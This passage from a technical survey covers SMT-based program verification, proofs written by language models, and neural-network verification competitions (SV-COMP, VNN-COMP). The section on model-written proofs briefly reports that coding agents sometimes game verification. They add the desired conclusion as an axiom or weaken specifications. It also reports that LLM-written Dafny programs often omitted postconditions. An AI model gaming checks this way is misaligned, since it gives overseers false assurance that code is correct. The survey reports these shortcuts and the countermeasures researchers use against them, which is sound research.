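An SMT solver checks all three almost instantly, and the results hold for every n. The solver does the arithmetic, but a person has to supply the contract and the invariant. If the engineer leaves out "x ≥ 0", the solver rejects the last obligation with a counterexample such as x = −1 and y = 2n + 2. The program is correct, but the engineer has to work out which fact is missing, and even a much faster solver would return the same counterexample.

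Some tools search for invariants automatically, but no algorithm can find a suitable one for every correct program.

The engineer must also choose a model of numbers. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that calls the SMT solver Z3, treats integers as unlimited. Verus checks Rust's machine integers, which can overflow. If y is a signed 32-bit integer, the program fails once n reaches 1,073,741,824. Bounded model checking would have to unroll the loop more than a billion times to reach that failure. A deductive verifier finds it with a single query about y + 2, and the engineer then adds an upper limit on n to the precondition.

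The verifier checks each function separately, relying only on the contracts of the functions that function calls. Most queries therefore stay small as the program grows, although a few may become unstable. Larger programs do require people to write more contracts and invariants.

### Fully automatic verifiers at SV-COMP

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests tools that run without human help. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer. The properties for C programs are general, such as that the program never reads memory it should not, never overflows a signed integer or always terminates. The organisers have therefore done the specification work, and few tasks check whether a program does what it was written to do.

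Beyer and Strejček (2025), in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, report on 62 verifiers and 33,353 C tasks. A year later, Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give results for 61 C verifiers and 36,402 C tasks. Each run could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. The same three tools took the top places both times:

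| Verifier | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer (first) | 16,677 (50%) | 16,550 (45%) |
| CPAchecker (second) | 20,506 (61%) | 21,632 (59%) |
| Symbiotic (third) | 14,324 (43%) | 16,158 (44%) |

UAutomizer won despite solving fewer tasks because the scoring weights all categories equally, regardless of size, and UAutomizer did better than CPAchecker on termination and concurrency. A tool earns two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. The two years are not directly comparable because the category for unreachable code alone gained more than 3,000 tasks.

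Results vary widely between properties. In 2026 the category winner solved 92 per cent of the memory-safety tasks but only 56 per cent of the tasks that involve checking whether a program can reach a forbidden point. On code from real systems, including Linux device drivers and an Intel security module, the winner, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394 tasks, or 44 per cent.

The total processor time gives a rough idea of how often tools ran out of time. In 2025 the organisers made 942,284 verification runs, which took 2,312 days, or about 212 seconds each. If a run that times out uses 900 seconds, at most 24 per cent of the runs can have timed out. Many failures must therefore have had another cause, such as a shortage of memory, an unsupported language feature or an analysis too coarse to decide the question. The average covers all tools, so the share of timeouts may be much higher for a particular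 tool.

Mopsa's success also suggests that other methods can matter as much as solver speed. Mopsa relies on abstract interpretation, which tracks approximate facts about variables, such as "x lies between 0 and 10", instead of using a solver to reason about exact runs. It averaged about 21 seconds per solved task in the systems category. The approximation keeps the analysis fast but sometimes prevents it from distinguishing a correct program from a faulty one.

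For many properties, a verifier must provide a witness, a file with evidence such as an invariant or a path to the error. A correct answer earns no points unless a separate program can confirm it using the witness. In the 2026 category for unreachable code, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 correct answers and CPAchecker 8,418, but CPAchecker won because checkers failed to confirm a quarter of ESBMC-kind's answers.

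People also have to prepare real code before an automatic verifier can work on it. For the Intel module, the organisers added a function that makes the verifier treat a block of memory as if it could hold any contents. With this and other improvements, the number of tasks from the module rose from 146 to 836. Such preparation is modelling work, and solver progress does not reduce it.

### Amazon's access policies

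Zelkova, Amazon's checker for cloud access policies, comes closer to leaving verification to the solver. A policy is a list of rules about who may do what with a resource, such as a storage folder. Zelkova translates the rules into an SMT formula to check, for example, whether the policy would allow any request from outside the customer's organisation. If the formula is satisfiable, the solution is such a request.

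*A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), by Neha Rungta of Amazon, describes how use of the tool grew from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years. The main obstacle to wider use was that most customers could not write a specification. Amazon's engineers therefore wrote a few general questions themselves, such as whether a resource is open to the public. They also built a service that summarises who has access, so customers only have to say whether that access is intended.

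The solver does nearly all the work for each query, and its speed matters because customers wait for the answer. The human effort went into modeling the policy language and choosing the questions, and Amazon could reuse that work for a billion queries. Such reuse is possible because policies are short, have no loops and share a few standard requirements. An ordinary program has its own purpose, so its owner needs a specification that nobody else has written.

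Compliance audits have a similar advantage because many customers face the same rules. Amazon says automated reasoning cut the time an outside auditor needed to produce evidence by 91 per cent.

### Newer solvers inside verification tools

The SAT solvers used in verification tools suggest that SAT speed is not the main limit, since developers would otherwise have a strong reason to adopt the newest ones. The 2026 SV-COMP report lists the solvers and other components that at least two of the competing tools use. The only dedicated SAT solvers on the list are MiniSat and Glucose, which first appeared in 2003 and 2009. Kissat and CaDiCaL are not on it, although they solve many more SAT competition instances than those two.

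This evidence is indirect. The list also includes SMT solvers, some of which contain newer SAT solvers, and it would miss a component that only one tool uses. Developers may also stay with MiniSat because it is easy to build into a program and works incrementally. But the evidence fits the finding of Kochemazov and colleagues that most recent SAT improvements helped little when a program calls the solver repeatedly.

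A newer solver can even make some queries slower, as Rungta reports happened when Zelkova moved from CVC4 to cvc5. For a service with many customers, better average performance does not make up for a query that used to work and now times out.

Engineers at Amazon wrote an SMT solver in about 2,000 lines of Rust that translates the whole formula into clauses and passes them to Kissat or to the parallel solver Mallob. It beat cvc5 and Z3 on two difficult families of competition formulas, "bcnscheduling" and "job_shop". Both families are scheduling problems, so the gain may not carry over to verifying programs.

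Mallob's developers now also offer it for bounded model checking. According to SAtRes, their 2026 paper on the system includes new measurements of incremental solving. Bounded model checking suits a fast solver because it needs no invariants and each extra step makes the formula larger.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and other hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code behaves as an abstract specification requires, and they published the costs in *seL4* (2009).

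| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | about 8,700 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines |
| Design and programming of the kernel | about 2 person-years |
| Proof specific to the kernel | about 11 person-years |
| Proof tools, libraries and other groundwork | about 9 person-years |

The proof of the seL4 kernel has about 23 lines for each line of C. People wrote it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step and can fill in some small steps itself. They had to find the invariants that connect the kernel's data structures and prove that every operation preserves them. A much faster SAT solver would have saved little of this time. Experience would have saved more, since Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take about six person-years to verify with the tools and methods they had by the end.

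The proof also depended on assumptions. In 2009, these included the correctness of the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models have changed proof writing, which took most of the effort on seL4, more than any other part of verification. A model writes code, invariants and intermediate lemmas, the verifier reports which steps fail, and the model tries again. The model does not have to be reliable, because a sound checker rejects a wrong proof.

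*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models solved 82.2 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 per cent in Verus and 26.8 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. These figures appear to count a task as solved if at least one of the tested models solved it, so a single model would do worse.

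In an easier kind of task, a model must restore the invariants and other hints removed from a Dafny program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model restored enough of them for about 89 per cent of the programs in the DafnyBench collection, and that all the tested models together did so for about 96 per cent. In the doubling program above, the model would have to supply "y + 2x = 2n and x ≥ 0".

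The differences between languages suggest that SMT solvers save the models some work. In Dafny, the solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out. The vericoding tasks differed between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications for all three and also found Dafny the most workable. Training data may explain part of the gap, since Verus is newer than Dafny and most Lean proofs are about mathematics.

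More recent Lean results are much higher. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software-verification tasks without special tools. The paper's own system solved all 100 with Anthropic's Opus 5, but under stricter rules it solved 96 at a high effort setting and 89 at a low one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, the system solved 100 tasks inside one coding tool and 67 to 70 inside another.

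Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 real software projects into Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent got credit for a project only if it proved every specification. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, and no agent completed any of another ten, even when it received working code and had to write only the proofs.

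The failures were mostly on specifications that involve several parts of a program, such as a protocol whose steps must stay consistent. Such projects need a shared library of lemmas, but agents tended to work on each specification separately. When agents could write their own code, they sometimes avoided a hard proof by choosing a simpler algorithm that met the same specifications. But on harder projects, a change to the code often broke proofs elsewhere. These are problems of design and planning, and Lean's checker can expose them without a fast SAT solver.

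Agents may also look for shortcuts, such as adding the desired conclusion as an axiom or weakening the specification until it is easy to prove. Ye and colleagues therefore copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh version of the project and reject proofs that use unapproved axioms.

Language models have also written the bulk of some complete verified programs. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) describes a compiler built in Lean with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He expects methods for checking code to become more important as agents write more of it.

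*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified checkers for the certificates of SAT and SMT solvers, without human review of the code. One checker processes LRAT proofs as fast as the fastest unverified checker. The project also used the checkers with Verus, so that Verus's results on the Rust packages tested no longer depend on Z3 being correct. This removes the risk of accepting a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer, which a faster solver would not do. It does not help with queries that Z3 cannot solve.

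### Whether the specification is right

In most of these benchmarks, people or existing projects supplied the specifications. *Vero*, for example, includes a bank ledger with the requirement that a new account has a balance of zero. On its own, this requirement would allow a program that also emptied every other account. Somebody has to notice the gap and add the missing requirement, because the prover has no information about what the bank wants.

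If a language model also writes the specification, a high rate of successful proofs can mean very little, because a weak specification is easier to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Verified but Vacuous* by reproducing another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote ten Dafny solutions to each of 164 short programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked basic properties of these programs, such as that they were well formed and would terminate, but not that they returned the right answer.

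The instructions largely caused this. The other team's example prompt contained no postcondition and stated the expected results as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes rather than proves. Nobody had clearly asked the model for a good specification, so it had not necessarily failed to write one. The acceptance rate was still a misleading measure of correctness.

Vempaty and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which a program passes if at least one postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification file. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs passed. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, as `y == 2 * n` is in the doubling program.

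Their own system writes a separate specification and requires the program to refer to it, but this does not ensure that the specification is right. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a program that always returns zero satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

To see how often something like this happens, they ran the verified programs on hidden tests:

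| Benchmark (Rust) | Problems | Verified programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 208 | 11.5% |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 687 | 14.8% |

A failed test could mean that the specification was wrong, that the test was faulty, or that the system made an error when it translated the verified Dafny program into Rust. If the tests and the translation are sound, roughly one verified program in eight did not do what the problem description asked. The true share may be higher, since programs that passed may still fail on untested inputs.

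The success rate is much lower when a system has to turn an informal description into a verified program by itself. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, Vempaty and colleagues report 7.8 per cent for their system, compared with published results of 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 per cent for a single attempt by Opus 4.7. The ranking is uncertain because the systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair mistakes. These results are also not directly comparable with the near-perfect Lean scores, because the tasks, languages and models differ. Still, the gap suggests that how well a system does when it is given a specification is a poor guide to how well it does when it has to start from an informal description.

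One partial check for specifications, which the VeriContest benchmark uses, turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program should accept 7 and reject 0. The weak specification accepts both, so the check exposes it. Somebody must still supply the examples, and the check misses any requirement they do not cover.

People make mistakes in specifications too. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in *Vero* by hand, then let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it. The agents found several errors that the reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't reveal that a specification omits something the user wanted if the specification is consistent and the reference code meets it.

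## Verifying neural networks

Writing a trained network as a logical formula is easy, but answering the resulting query is hard. The most successful tools rely mainly on bounds that they compute on graphics processors, and they make little use of the techniques that made SAT solvers fast.

### From a network to a query

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In most of the networks below this function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU unit can therefore be written as a linear equation for the sum and two cases for the output.

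Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, z. The property to prove is that z is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. As with the airlock controller, the query combines a description of the system with the negated property:

| Part | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Weighted sums | s₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ |
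| First ReLU | (s₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ = s₁) or (s₁ ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0) |
| Second ReLU | (s₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ = s₂) or (s₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0) |
| Output | z = h₁ − 2h₂ |
| Negated property | z < 0.5 |

The property holds if no numbers satisfy all the constraints that describe the network and a violation of the property. Once the verifier has chosen a case for every ReLU, active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and a linear programming solver can check those quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so the verifier first bounds their inputs to rule out one case for as many ReLUs as it can.

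Here s₁ lies between 1 and 4. It is never negative, so h₁ = s₁ and the first unit needs no split. The second sum, s₂, lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit stays undecided.

The simplest bound on z uses only these ranges. Since h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1, z is at least 1 − 2 = −1. This bound is too weak because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.

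A better bound keeps track of the inputs. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₂ ≤ (s₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this gives z ≥ (2x₁ + x₂ + 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2x₂, which is at least 0. That is still short of 0.5, so the verifier splits the second unit:

| Case | h₂ | z | Smallest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 3x₂ + 1 | 1 |
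| s₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 | 1 |

In both cases z is at least 1, which proves the property. The bounds reduced four combinations to two.

### Local robustness

Most queries in the research literature concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Suppose a classifier computes a score fⱼ(x) for each class j and assigns the input x₀ to class c. It is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if, for every input x:

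if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for every j ≠ c

If an image's 256 brightness levels are scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets every colour value change by one level. If z in the small network is one class's score minus another's, the proof above shows that the network is robust at the input (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.5.

A proof of this kind covers one input and the inputs near it, and it does not show that robustness is the property an engineer wants.

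### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, presented an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints. This is probably the adapted solver that Barrett said scaled orders of magnitude further than earlier methods, though the paper reports networks one order of magnitude larger.

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input and repairs the mismatch as it runs. In the example above, it might start from x₁ = x₂ = 0, s₂ = 0 and h₂ = 0.3. This gives z = 0.4 and satisfies every linear constraint, but h₂ should be 0. Reluplex changes one of the two values to match the other, then uses simplex steps to repair any linear constraint this breaks. It splits a unit into two cases only when these repairs do not fix the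 mismatch, and many units never need a split.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as SAT because a ReLU can represent a clause. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r) is 1 when the clause p ∨ q ∨ r is true and 0 when it is false. Additional units can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.

The case study in the Reluplex paper was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) still uses it as a benchmark. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six others to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days,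 and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

### Mixed-integer encodings and bound propagation

Another approach hands the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, a program for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Vincent Tjeng and colleagues published such an encoding for robustness in 2019. If the sum s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, a variable d that must be 0 or 1 can represent the choice of case:

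h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ s − l·(1 − d)

These constraints force h = s when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The solver first lets d be any number from 0 to 1. The second unit of the example has l = −1 and u = 1, so adding the last two constraints gives 2h₂ ≤ s₂ + 1, the same straight-line bound as before. A narrower range from l to u gives a tighter bound on h, so a good mixed-integer encoding needs a narrow range for every unit.

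Bound propagation computes these bounds layer by layer. For soundness, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) requires the set computed for each layer to contain every output the layer can produce. If the final set satisfies the property, the network does too. Many tools use zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, so all the loss of precision comes from undecided ReLUs.

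Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. It never proves a false property, but it often fails to prove a true one because the errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer doubled the width of the bounds, twenty layers would widen them about a millionfold. Branching removes this limitation for ReLU networks. The verifier splits an undecided unit or cuts the input region in half, then bounds each part separately. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Cutting the input region works best for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

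The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, developed by researchers at several American universities. The α and β in its name are two sets of adjustable numbers. For an undecided unit, h ≥ α·s is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts every unit's α by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as it can. When the tool splits a unit, it adds the new condition, such as s₂ ≥ 0, to the bound with an adjustable weight β. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many sub-cases at once.

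### Clause learning for networks

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, brings back conflict-driven clause learning. It follows the lazy SMT design. A SAT-style search chooses which units are active (have positive sums), and bound propagation acts as the theory solver. For example, if the bounds show that the property cannot fail when unit 3 is active and unit 8 is inactive, NeuralSAT learns the clause ¬a₃ ∨ a₈, where aᵢ means that unit i is active. Recent versions of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, have also added clause learning.

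α,β-CROWN has something similar. It adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds, and it can derive some of them from branches it has already ruled out. These play much the same role as learned clauses, but the tool uses them inside its bound calculation and has no need of a SAT solver.

### The competition from 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. Twelve teams took part in its second year, which used standard file formats and rented cloud machines (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year up to 2022. The verifier α,β-CROWN has won every edition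 since 2021.

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, regardless of how many instances the benchmark has. Since 2025, speed within the time limit has not affected the score.

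Each tool's developers vote on the benchmarks, and those that get at least half of the votes form the regular track. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The table shows the top four of the track's 13 tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry.

| Place | Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
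| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

NeuralSAT missed third place because of its wrong answers. On one benchmark it had 963 correct results but 86 wrong ones, so it scored no points there. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, combining methods from existing tools.

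The winner's 94 per cent reflects the choice of benchmarks more than how well neural networks in general can be verified. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers set by training). The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. For some of these, the team removed the instances that its basic method could already prove, which made the benchmarks harder for every tool, but the remaining instances still suit the kinds of network its own tool supports.

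The totals do not show a trend either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in 2025, but that year's regular track had only 16 benchmarks. Both reports list a fixed set of benchmarks for tracking progress as an idea for future years. The competition cannot provide a doubling time until such a set exists or someone reruns the old tools, as the SAT Museum did for SAT solvers.

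### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, each requiring that a particular image keep its class when certain pixels change slightly. The changes can affect anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, as a selection of the benchmarks shows:

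| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the number of undecided units than on the number of parameters. If only a few pixels change a little, most units in a huge network stay in the same case throughout, and the verifier has few units to split on. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function. The rewritten networks are harder to verify.

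The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1. No tool proved any property of these networks, and the tools solved instances only by finding counterexamples.

### What produced the gains

The competition reports do not separate the effects of better bounds, clause learning, hardware and training, but they contain some useful comparisons.

SuperSimple uses the same library of bounds as α,β-CROWN but never branches. It proved 120 of the 121 provable properties in a malware-detection benchmark, so good bounds were almost sufficient there. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. Much of the difference must come from branching, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and its developer did not tune it for each benchmark. Refinements to branching can still bring large gains. α,β-CROWN's developers say that a technique they added in 2025, which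 discards parts of the input region early, more than halved the running time on one type of control network.

The effect of clause learning is less obvious. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, so a tool that uses clause learning can perform well, but NeuralSAT also relies on bound propagation and a GPU. The two tools that solved the most instances in 2026 list neither clause learning nor a SAT solver among their methods, so a faster Kissat would not help them. Progress in SAT solving could help network verification indirectly, through ideas such as learning from failed branches, but the competition results don't show that this has made more than a modest contribution.

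The effect of hardware is hard to isolate because the leading tools were designed around GPUs. PyRAT ran on CPUs in 2025 and on a GPU in 2026, and came third both times with about three-quarters of the maximum score. This is weak evidence about hardware, because the developers of PyRAT and its rivals had also improved their tools in the meantime.

Memory is a more definite limit. Standard tools keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Expressing bounds on 10,000 units in terms of VGGNet-16's 150,528 inputs takes about 1.5 billion coefficients, or 6 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the lower and upper bounds need separate sets. The GPU in the competition had 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt methods from the training of large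 models to spread this data over several GPUs. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests faster bound calculations on 44 networks, some with millions of units. Such work makes it practical to compute bounds for larger networks, but it does not tighten them.

Certified training can help with that. The training program computes bounds around each example and penalises the network if they allow a wrong answer, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows three of the networks, all for the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness.

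| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Only 5 per cent of the 60,000 queries timed out. But networks trained without such constraints classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so making a network verifiable considerably reduces its accuracy. Similarly, the wider network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier could prove less about it. For verifying the robustness of image classifiers, the choice of training method may therefore matter as much as the choice of verifier, but changing the training method does not help someone who needs to verify an existing network.

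### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that do not split into two linear cases. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. They also use softmax, which turns a list of scores sᵢ into weights by dividing each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of these exponentials. Simple bounds on these operations can be very loose. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, the interval bound on a·b is also −1 to 1, even if a and b are always equal, so that their product is never negative. α,β-CROWN can divide the range of such a function into pieces and bound each piece separately, but the number of pieces has no natural limit, whereas ReLU needs only two.

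The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a version that is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved robustness with ε = 1/255 for 123 of 200 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

A tool called ACT officially did better, with proofs for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong search found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent.

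The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as these vision transformers. If the size of transformers that can feasibly be verified doubled every two years, it would take about 47 years to reach that of the largest language models. No measurement supports this or any other growth rate, and parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, but the gap is far too large for a modest speed-up to matter.

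Recent research still concentrates on single operations. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) seeks tighter bounds by optimising softmax exactly, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) addresses attention, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines the bounds in steps. Some work aims at whole language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to these models using the verifier CORA, and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. In September 2026 NeuralSAT's developers published *Zonogpt*, whose subtitle describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

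A small change is also harder to define for text, since words do not vary continuously. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) considers replacing words with synonyms and proposes formal certificates of fairness. The safeNLP benchmark instead uses a language model to convert each sentence into 30 numbers. A small network with 128 ReLU units then uses these numbers to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the rewordings. The verifier must show that the small network gives every point in the box the right class.

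α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a rewording that lands outside the box has no guarantee. Conversely, a counterexample may be a point in the box that no actual sentence produces.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests a different approach that does not use bounds. It would relate types of transformer to simpler models of computation whose abilities theorists already understand. This could show what a given design can and cannot do in principle, but it would not prove a property of a particular trained model.

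### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum in parentheses rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add the terms of the same weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

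This affected the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the regular track twice, once with an exact check and once accepting counterexamples that missed by at most 0.000001. The second check accepted more counterexamples, and these contradicted other tools' claims to have proved the same properties:

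| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Some of these proofs may have been correct for the original property, since a tolerance changes the property being checked. As a compromise for 2026, Ladner and colleagues require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and use a fixed program to compute the network's output. If that output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that no such rule gives an answer that is valid on every machine.

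Verifiers also round their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for this when it runs on a CPU, but they do not say so for its GPU mode. Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin, such as one showing z ≥ 1 when the property requires only z ≥ 0.5, but it might invalidate a proof that only just succeeds.

### Wrong answers and proof certificates

Other errors come from bugs or from the method itself. The competition counts both false proofs and invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, though invalid counterexamples are easier to catch and much less dangerous. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers in 2026, and its developer attributes many of them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

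Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One encodes random SAT formulas with known answers as networks, using ReLU clauses like the one above. SuperSimple gave wrong answers on 14 of that benchmark's 100 instances. The other, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. On it, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

A tool can also get a correct score without proving the property. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer says that such answers are unsound. In 2026 it still got credit for 204 of them, because no other tool had found a counterexample. NNV also has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

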